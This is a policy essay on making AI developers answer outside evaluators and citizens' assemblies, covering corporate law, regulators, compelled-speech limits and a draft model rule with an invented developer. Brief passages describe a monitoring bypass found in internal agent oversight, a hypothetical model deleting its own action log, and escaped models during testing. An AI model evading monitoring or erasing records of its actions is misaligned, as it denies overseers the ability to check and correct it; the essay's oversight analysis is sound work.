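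The best reply to this is that funds with shares in almost every large company should want more caution than a founder does, because a serious AI accident could damage their other holdings. Some investors do look beyond one company's profits. In a version of the Alphabet data proposal in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight*, investors ask the company to assess risks to "public welfare" as well as to its finances. But even a fund that owns the whole market counts only harms that reduce company profits, and an illness or death may reduce them very little. The 2026 votes suggest that the funds' motive for caution is still too weak to win a majority.

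Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue over this balance, so members of the public who own no shares cannot use this duty to challenge a release. At a listed company, shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue.

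### Regulators that can say no

A regulator has the most influence when it can keep a product off the market until it gets a satisfactory answer. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after publishing an explanation of how it used personal data in training, offering people a way to object, and asking users to confirm their age. The regulator got an explanation and a change in conduct, though the case concerned privacy rather than the dangers of a model.

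The attorneys general of California and Delaware had similar leverage over OpenAI's reorganisation, because they oversee charities. OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but in May 2025, after discussions with both offices, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The officials could have gone to court to block the plan, so OpenAI had to persuade them, not just publish its reasons.

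The European AI Office has comparable powers but was still preparing its first formal cases in early December 2026. The American state laws contain little about poor explanations.

### Courts and false explanations

Courts are better at punishing false explanations than weak ones, as the German experience with governance declarations suggests. In the United States, going public increases a developer's legal risk, because companies may not mislead investors about anything important to their investment decisions. If a listed developer claimed to have run a safety test that it had skipped, and its share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue for their losses. They would have a much weaker case if the company had admitted skipping the test and given a poor reason.

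SpaceX has made such lawsuits harder. Its bylaws send shareholder disputes to arbitration and restrict class actions and jury trials, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). Without a class action, a shareholder who lost $1,000 would have to bring a claim alone, which would rarely be worth the cost. The SEC can still sue, because a company's bylaws do not bind a regulator.

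Promises to the public can be even harder to enforce. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued to undo its conversion to a for-profit business. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found he had filed too late, O'Brien reports.

A lawsuit over harm had a quicker effect. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and about a week later the company announced parental controls. Press coverage probably contributed, and the lawsuit concerned the product itself rather than a false account of it. Still, the case suggests that a developer may act long before a court reaches a verdict.

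### Customers and insurers

Governments have considerable purchasing power and can refuse to buy a model unless its developer answers outside evaluators. But they may use that power to seek fewer restrictions instead, and a developer may give up the business rather than agree. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

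Business customers have changed OpenAI's conduct where their own interests were at stake. In March 2023, the company stopped training its models on data that businesses sent through its API, unless they agreed. Chief executive Sam Altman said customers clearly did not want OpenAI to train on their data. A bank buying an AI model will likewise want to know whether the model leaks account details, but it has less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

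Insurers could charge developers more, or refuse to cover them, if they ignored evaluators' advice. Insurers have a direct interest in accurate explanations because they pay when something goes wrong. But they can also exclude AI from their policies, which would leave them no reason to read the explanations. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to do this. Insurance is also poorly suited to disasters that would cost more than any insurer could pay. So far there is little public evidence that an insurer has changed a developer's decision about a model.

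### Employees and the press

Employees could help enforce explanations because they may know that one is false before anyone else does, and because developers depend on staff who could easily find other jobs. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he returned within days.

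The employees' protest at OpenAI strengthened the chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him. Many of them stood to make money from a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. Staff who own shares have some of the same incentives as investors. This also matters at Anthropic, where employees' votes can help the founders overrule the trust.

Journalists can publicise disputes inside a company. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares if they did not sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and within about a week OpenAI said it would drop the condition. The agreements had made it harder for former employees to contradict the company, so ending them made its explanations easier to check.

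The story was easy to understand and embarrassing to OpenAI. A weak reason for rejecting one of an evaluator's 22 recommendations would attract less attention. Reporters are also likely to lose interest by the fifth time a company gives a similar reason, although repeated refusals may matter more than a single one.

### The ruling against Nasdaq's diversity rule

American regulators have tried comply-or-explain for company boards and lost in court. In August 2021 the SEC approved a rule requiring most Nasdaq-listed companies to have at least two diverse directors or explain why they did not. One was to be a woman, and the other a member of a racial minority or LGBTQ. Nasdaq did not intend to judge the explanations.

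On 11 December 2024, in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the SEC's approval of the diversity rule by nine votes to eight. The majority held that an exchange's rules must serve the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, such as preventing fraud and manipulation. It found that the diversity rule did not serve those purposes, and that disclosure was not a sufficient purpose on its own. The dissenting judges thought the SEC was entitled to approve a private exchange's rule when many investors wanted the information.

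The court decided what the SEC may approve under one law, not whether comply-or-explain is constitutional. By the same reasoning, an exchange rule requiring AI developers to answer a citizens' assembly would probably fail. A rule on external evaluations would have a better chance, because investors could lose money if a company concealed a failed safety test. But the exchange would have to justify the rule as protection for investors, which would leave out harms that don't affect the share price.

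Congress could avoid this problem by writing the duty into law itself, as it has done before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers and a financial expert on their audit committee, and to explain why if they lack either.

### Limits on compelled speech

Even a federal or state law must respect the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make companies speak. Courts more readily uphold laws that require a business to provide factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed such requirements in advertising if they were reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

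Two 2024 rulings by the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit show how a law that requires companies to explain themselves may be unconstitutional. One California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found this probably unconstitutional because it made companies reveal their opinions on contested political subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court objected to another California law, which required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. Businesses would have given those assessments to the state in confidence, so keeping an explanation confidential does not necessarily solve the problem.

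The number of explanations a rule requires also matters. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit ruled against a Florida law that required social media platforms to give a detailed reason each time they removed a post, partly because they remove so many. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2024 and asked for a fuller analysis, so it is not a firm precedent. An AI developer that had to answer 20 recommendations a year would find it harder to object to the burden than a platform would.

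These cases concerned what social media companies allow people to say, and a court might treat safety tests of an AI model differently. The legally safest laws would regulate conduct, for example by requiring developers to give evaluators four weeks with a model before release. A law could also require developers to disclose facts about their own products, such as which recommendations they had followed, which tests they had run and when.

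It is harder to compel developers to give reasons than to state facts, though some reasons are themselves factual claims. For example, a developer might reject an evaluator's advice because the test used an outdated version of its model. But if it rejects an assembly's advice on AI companions for children, it may have to defend a view about childhood and personal freedom, which a court would be more likely to see as compelled opinion. A law on external evaluations therefore looks easier to defend than one on citizens' assemblies, unless developers only have to tell an assembly what they decided and what evidence they relied on.

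The government has more freedom when it is the customer. It can require a developer to respond to evaluators as a condition of a contract. But the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding to control what an organisation says outside the funded programme, so the condition would have to concern the models the government was buying.

A developer can also voluntarily promise to answer an assembly or evaluator. The First Amendment is no obstacle to this, since nobody has compelled the developer to speak. A false public answer could still break laws against deceiving customers or investors. European countries are not bound by the First Amendment, and if one of them required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model, Americans could read those reasons too.

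## Which conditions carry over, and a rule built on them

A duty to explain helps outsiders only if the explanations are worth reading, and most existing regimes have produced many weak ones. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Who sets the standard | How specific | Deadline | Who reads the answer | Who checks delivery | Consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK governance code | FRC | Numbered provisions | Annual report | Shareholders | FRC, by sample | Votes, share sales | Compliance rose; many weak explanations |
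| German declaration | National code body | Separate recommendations | Yearly | Shareholders | Courts, if someone sues | Annulled votes | Strong reason to admit departures |
| Danish data ethics | Each company | No minimum content | Annual report | Customers, a few investors | No routine check of content | Little in practice | Half had a policy; 16% neither had one nor explained |
| Belgian dialogue | Citizens' assembly | Separate recommendations | Progress meeting within a year | Assembly members | Citizens' Council | Public questioning | 41 adopted, some in modified form |
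| French convention | 150 citizens | 149 proposals | None | The public | No permanent body | Embarrassment | 20% adopted as written, 51% modified |
| NTSB | The Board | Separate recommendations | 90 days, or 30 if urgent | The Board and Congress | The Board | Item stays open on the record | Most eventually adopted, hundreds open |
| Coroners' reports | Coroner | Concerns about a death | 56 days | Coroner and public | Nobody | Name on a list | 28% unanswered |
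| Meta's Oversight Board | The board | Separate recommendations | 60 days | The board and public | The board, partly with Meta's data | Criticism | Published proof of action on a third |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | OpenAI's own drafts | None | The public | Nobody | None | A clarification adopted, two larger changes not |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | Detailed measures | Set by the regulator's requests | AI Office | AI Office | Fines, withdrawal of a model | First cases in preparation |
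| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer decides | 30 days after a change | The public | No compulsory audit | Fine of up to $1 million | Little evidence yet |

Outsiders learned most where they had written separate recommendations and were still there to read the replies. The cases differ in too many other ways to show how much each feature contributed. Even the NTSB, which has most of these features, waits years for action on some recommendations.

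### A precise standard

American state laws let developers write their own safety frameworks, so a developer can make its standards vaguer when revising them. Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that was speeding up research and development, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened its thresholds. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of developers' frameworks and documents this and many similar changes.

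Outside evaluators can supply the missing precision. For example, before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, the evaluation group METR asked it to report how often the model refused dangerous requests before and after retraining. Readers can check whether the paper includes those figures.

Citizens' assemblies find this harder. The members of the Swiss assembly run by the EPFL AI Center asked that everyone keep the choice of whether to use AI, which a developer could agree to without changing anything it does.

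Open consultations produce even broader results. In 2026, California invited every resident to join one on AI. The strongest themes included holding AI companies accountable for harm, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, a proposal that a developer could accept or refuse. The governor's office presented the results as a guide for policy decisions.

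Many places therefore lack a precise standard, but one is fairly easy to create. An independent drafter can turn an assembly's wishes into numbered recommendations, as long as the members vote on the final wording.

### Repeated reports that readers can compare

British companies report every year against the same numbered provisions, so a reader can easily compare two reports. AI developers also publish new versions of their frameworks, but they often don't list what changed.

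Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published some account of its changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, such as changes to a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. For 252 of them (64%), a reader of the developer's account would not have learned which way the commitment had changed. For 118 (30%), the account did not even mention the type of commitment involved.

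Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers did not identify 70% of these changes in their accounts of the revisions, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

A good explanation of one departure can distract readers from dozens of others. Anthropic explained at some length why its February 2026 revision dropped its commitment to pause, but its account did not identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. One of those 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

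The percentages are uncertain because AI models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently. The models disagreed most about whether an account had fully or only partly identified a change. But when two other models classified a sample of the same changes, their results differed from Zhu's by only a few points.

California's duty to justify changes does not solve this problem, because a developer can give reasons for a revision without listing what it revised. The EU code requires a changelog, but a general description may be enough. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. They could also publish a redline, a copy with every edit marked, as Anthropic has done for five of its seven revisions. Software can produce a redline in seconds, so this is probably the easiest missing condition to create.

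### A reader with power

Outside shareholders rarely have the votes to overrule the people who control the leading American developers, and they may not want to. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Investors could read this warning before buying shares. The company still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.

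The European AI Office has the power that shareholders lack, but developers send it their answers in private. A law could require public answers and let a regulator punish missing or false ones.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) say that rival developers are also readers. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter would prefer a share of the stag, but will chase a hare instead if he suspects that another is about to leave. Similarly, a developer might slow down if it could be sure its competitors were slowing down too.

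Landemore, a political theorist, and Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that evaluators cannot provide this assurance if developers engage them and set the risk thresholds. They want a citizens' assembly that is independent of both developers and governments. People could trust an assembly more, but its members could not inspect a training run themselves and would still need evaluators.

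The argument also depends on what developers want. In a stag hunt, every hunter prefers cooperation to going alone. But a developer that would rather win the race than slow down with everyone else would not wait, even with better information about its rivals.

### An independent check on the facts

The case of OpenAI's gpt-oss models shows why someone other than the developer should track which recommendations it adopts. METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations on OpenAI's testing methods. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. In the model card published with the models, OpenAI reported that it had clarified its criteria for rating a model as highly capable. METR replied that OpenAI had still not published clear criteria. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them.

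METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the company's paper, though it says its conclusions did not change. An evaluator in this position can correct the developer's score only with the developer's permission.

The case also suggests that publishing more reasons would take little extra work. OpenAI says it gave METR its reasons for not adopting some recommendations, and METR confirms this. Yet the model card gives reasons for only three of the 11 recommendations that OpenAI did not act on. One of these was to run several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected "limited" gains from doing more, but it gave no figures.

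Better checks are coming. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access similar to its employees'. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. A tester with access only to the finished model would probably have missed this. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators.

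This condition could therefore soon hold at two developers, if the evaluators can publish what they find. There may not be enough evaluators for other developers. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### Departures that someone can reverse in time

Hikma combined its top two jobs for ten weeks and then separated them again. If shareholders had objected strongly, the board could have separated them sooner. AI developers can also reverse many of their choices. A company that lets a chatbot send messages to children can turn the feature off tomorrow, although it cannot undo any harm the messages have already caused.

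Other departures are permanent. When OpenAI published its reasons for not following some of the advice on gpt-oss, anyone could already download the models, so even an excellent objection would have come too late to prevent the release.

Harm can also come before a release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer's attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites happened while companies were testing unreleased models. A duty to explain departures at release would not have covered them. This condition holds for only some of a developer's decisions, and good drafting cannot create it where it is missing.

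### Checking a finding and answering a value judgement

An evaluator's finding is a claim about what happened, so someone can check the developer's reply. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model deleted the log of its own actions in 6 of 40 trials, a rate of 15%. The developer replies that it has fixed the fault and that the new version did not delete its log in ten trials. If the rate were still 15%, ten clean trials would happen by luck about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). The evaluator should ask for more trials, such as forty. Forty clean trials would happen by luck less than twice in a thousand times (0.85⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0015), so they would be good evidence that something had changed.

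An assembly's recommendation cannot be true or false in this way. Suppose the members decide that companies should not sell AI companions to children, because a company should not profit from a child's need for friends. The developer replies that 90% of its young users are satisfied. Even if the figure is right, the reply does not address the members' reason, because they did not say that children disliked the product.

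A better reply would address the members' reason, even if it didn't persuade all of them. For example, the developer could offer the companion free, only to children in long-term hospital care and only at their doctors' request. An assembly therefore has to publish its reasons along with its recommendations, and some of its members have to meet again to judge the reply.

### A model rule

The following draft uses the features that worked in the existing cases.

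1. A developer must answer every numbered recommendation from a recognised citizens' assembly and every numbered finding from a recognised evaluator.
2. It must publish its answers within 60 days. If the evaluator marks a finding as urgent, the developer must answer within 30 days and before it releases the model.
3. It must mark each recommendation as accepted, already done or refused. If it accepts only part, it must treat the rest as refused. For each finding, it must say whether it agrees with the facts and what it will do.
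4. It may postpone a decision on a recommendation once, for up to 90 days.
5. If it refuses a recommendation, or decides not to act on a finding, it must give its reason, the evidence, the remaining risk, any alternative measure and a date for review.
6. It must keep the original wording and numbering, and list every later change to its answers.
7. Delegates from the assembly and the evaluator may inspect the evidence and publish a reply beside the answer. The developer may remove sensitive details but must show where it has done so.
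8. A monitoring body fines the developer for missing or false answers. It grades explanations as specific or boilerplate and publishes the grades, but it cannot overrule a refusal.
9. The developer cannot use an explanation to avoid a duty that the law has made mandatory.

The 60-day limit is the one Meta already accepts from its Oversight Board, and is close to the two months the British government has to answer a parliamentary report such as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The fourth clause is there because Meta can meet its deadline by saying it is still assessing feasibility. The fifth adapts the FRC's criteria for a good explanation.

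Limits on compelled speech might prevent an American version of the rule from requiring labs to explain why they refuse an assembly's recommendation, which would make their replies less informative.

The rule also needs a limit on how many assemblies and recommendations a developer must answer. A developer that sells in 50 countries could face 50 assemblies and a thousand recommendations a year, and would probably answer most of the recommendations with boilerplate. One recognised assembly per country every two years, with at most 20 recommendations, would be more manageable. Smaller countries could share an assembly.

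### How published proposals compare

Charnock and colleagues' proposal comes closest to this rule for evaluators. They want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would then publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a timetable, and its reasons for declining any others. It would also publish progress updates. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

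They recommend that developers start doing this now, so it has no fines. They also set no deadline for the developer's reply. In their summary of recommendations, they ask developers to give reasons for declining any recommendation, but in the discussion they ask for reasons only on "key" ones. OpenAI's model card would nearly meet the looser version, even though it left eight refusals unexplained.

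One of their ideas would improve the model rule. A developer would have to give evaluators any information they requested or tell them its specific reason for refusing. This would apply comply-or-explain to access as well as to recommendations.

Proposals for assemblies put less pressure on developers. Ovadya and colleagues sketch a hypothetical British assembly in which 100 people deliberate for 60 hours about AI persuasion. The government would commit to responding publicly to their main recommendations, but developers would not have to respond.

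Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a worldwide consultation that would begin on developers' chatbots, continue through online deliberation and end in a global citizens' assembly. No court could enforce the resulting constitution for AI. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments ignore with some damage to their reputation. The model rule is narrower, but a developer would know exactly which sentence it had to answer and by when.

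An article in Tech Policy Press goes further and proposes that a representative council of 100 people select three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates. Members would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose among complete texts, some of them supplied by developers, so they could not ask for something that no candidate included.

Developers have made proposals too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's framework for regulation gives far more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would do the assessing. A duty to answer evaluators would achieve little until those methods, thresholds and bodies exist.

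### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer called Halden receives 20 recommendations from a citizens' assembly on chatbots and young people, and five findings from an evaluator that has tested its new model.

Recommendation 7 is "Do not let chatbots send unprompted messages to users under 16." The members explain that children find it hard to ignore a message that seems to come from a friend. Halden could answer with boilerplate:

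> We take the wellbeing of young people extremely seriously and keep all our features under regular review.

Nothing in this answer shows whether Halden sends such messages or intends to stop. A specific answer might read:

> We accept this in part. On 3 October we stopped sending messages that invite users under 16 to return to a conversation. We still send reminders that users set themselves, such as for homework. They contain no greeting and do not open a chat. We may miss some children because they gave a false age. We will publish an estimate of how many by 1 March, and review the reminders then.

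The assembly's delegates can check the date, look at a reminder and ask for the estimate in March. Halden's answer also addresses the members' reason, because a plain reminder is less likely to seem like a message from a friend. The members may still want the reminders to stop. Under the rule, the answer counts as a refusal with a specific explanation, because Halden kept part of what the assembly wanted it to end.

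The monitoring body scores all 25 answers the same way. A finding counts as accepted if Halden agrees with it and acts on it.

| Halden's answer | Assembly's recommendations | Evaluator's findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, with new action | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Already done | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Not followed, specific explanation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not followed, boilerplate | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No answer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
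| Total | 20 | 5 | 25 |

Halden could announce that it has accepted 13 of 25 items, or 52%. But it was already doing six of those, so outsiders prompted new action on only seven (28%). It gave a specific explanation for five of the 12 items it did not follow, and ignored three.

The monitoring body would immediately fine Halden for the three missing answers. It should also publish the items, because the totals count them all equally. If the unanswered finding is the one about deleted logs, it matters more than all six things Halden was already doing.

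### Using the scores to choose mandatory items

One developer's answers from one year are too few to decide whether an item should become compulsory. If eight developers instead answered the same three items every year for three years, there would be 24 answers to each item. These figures are also invented.

| Item | Accepted | Specific | Boilerplate | No answer | Specific ÷ no answer | Specific ÷ (boilerplate + no answer) |
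|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give evaluators four weeks with a model before release | 15 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Send no unprompted messages to under-16s | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Publish a repeat test after a failed one | 21 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues used the first ratio for British companies. It does not work for the repeat tests, because every developer answered but none gave a specific reason. Counting boilerplate together with missing answers, as in the last column, avoids this problem.

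Four weeks' access should probably become mandatory, because developers that withheld it usually gave no specific reason. Legislators should first read the two good explanations. If both developers had to release a model quickly to fix a dangerous fault in an older one, the law could make an exception for such releases. Requiring repeat tests is an even easier choice, since nearly every developer publishes them and the others gave no real reason for not doing so.

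The recommendation on messages should stay under comply-or-explain for now. Eight specific explanations suggest that it is too broad, so the next assembly could consider exempting reminders that children set themselves.

Developers might learn to write detailed but bad explanations to keep an item optional. The monitoring body can reduce this problem for evaluators' findings by counting an explanation as boilerplate if its facts turn out to be wrong. It cannot check a value judgement this way. A low ratio on an assembly's item shows that developers have not engaged with it, but an elected legislature should still decide whether to turn it into law.

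*From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends a similar progression for AI as a whole. Governments would begin with broad principles and close oversight, then adopt more specific rules as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise. The scores would provide some evidence of when an item was ready for a more specific rule.

### When an explanation is the wrong tool

Some duties should be mandatory from the start, whatever the scores would be. An explanation can prevent harm only if someone can read it, object and stop the developer in time. When that isn't possible, and the potential harm is severe and would fall on people who had no say, waiting three years for better evidence is too risky.

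The clearest example is the release of a downloadable model that has failed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Secure containment during dangerous tests belongs in the same group, because an escaped model can attack other systems before the public knows the test is taking place.

Since safety tests can be wrong, a mandatory pause would work better than a ban based on a test score. If an evaluator reported a severe and irreversible risk, the developer would have to wait while a regulator examined the evidence. The developer could explain why it thought the test was wrong before the regulator decided whether to let it go ahead.

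A pause triggered by a false alarm could delay a useful medical model by weeks, and rivals might try to exploit the power that evaluators would gain. The regulator would need a deadline, and the law would need a rule for when the regulator misses it. The developer could reasonably be free to proceed with most products, but if a model might help someone start an epidemic, the pause should continue until the regulator decides. A citizens' assembly would be well suited to choosing which risks warrant the longer pause, since the choice depends on how much delay people will accept for how much safety.
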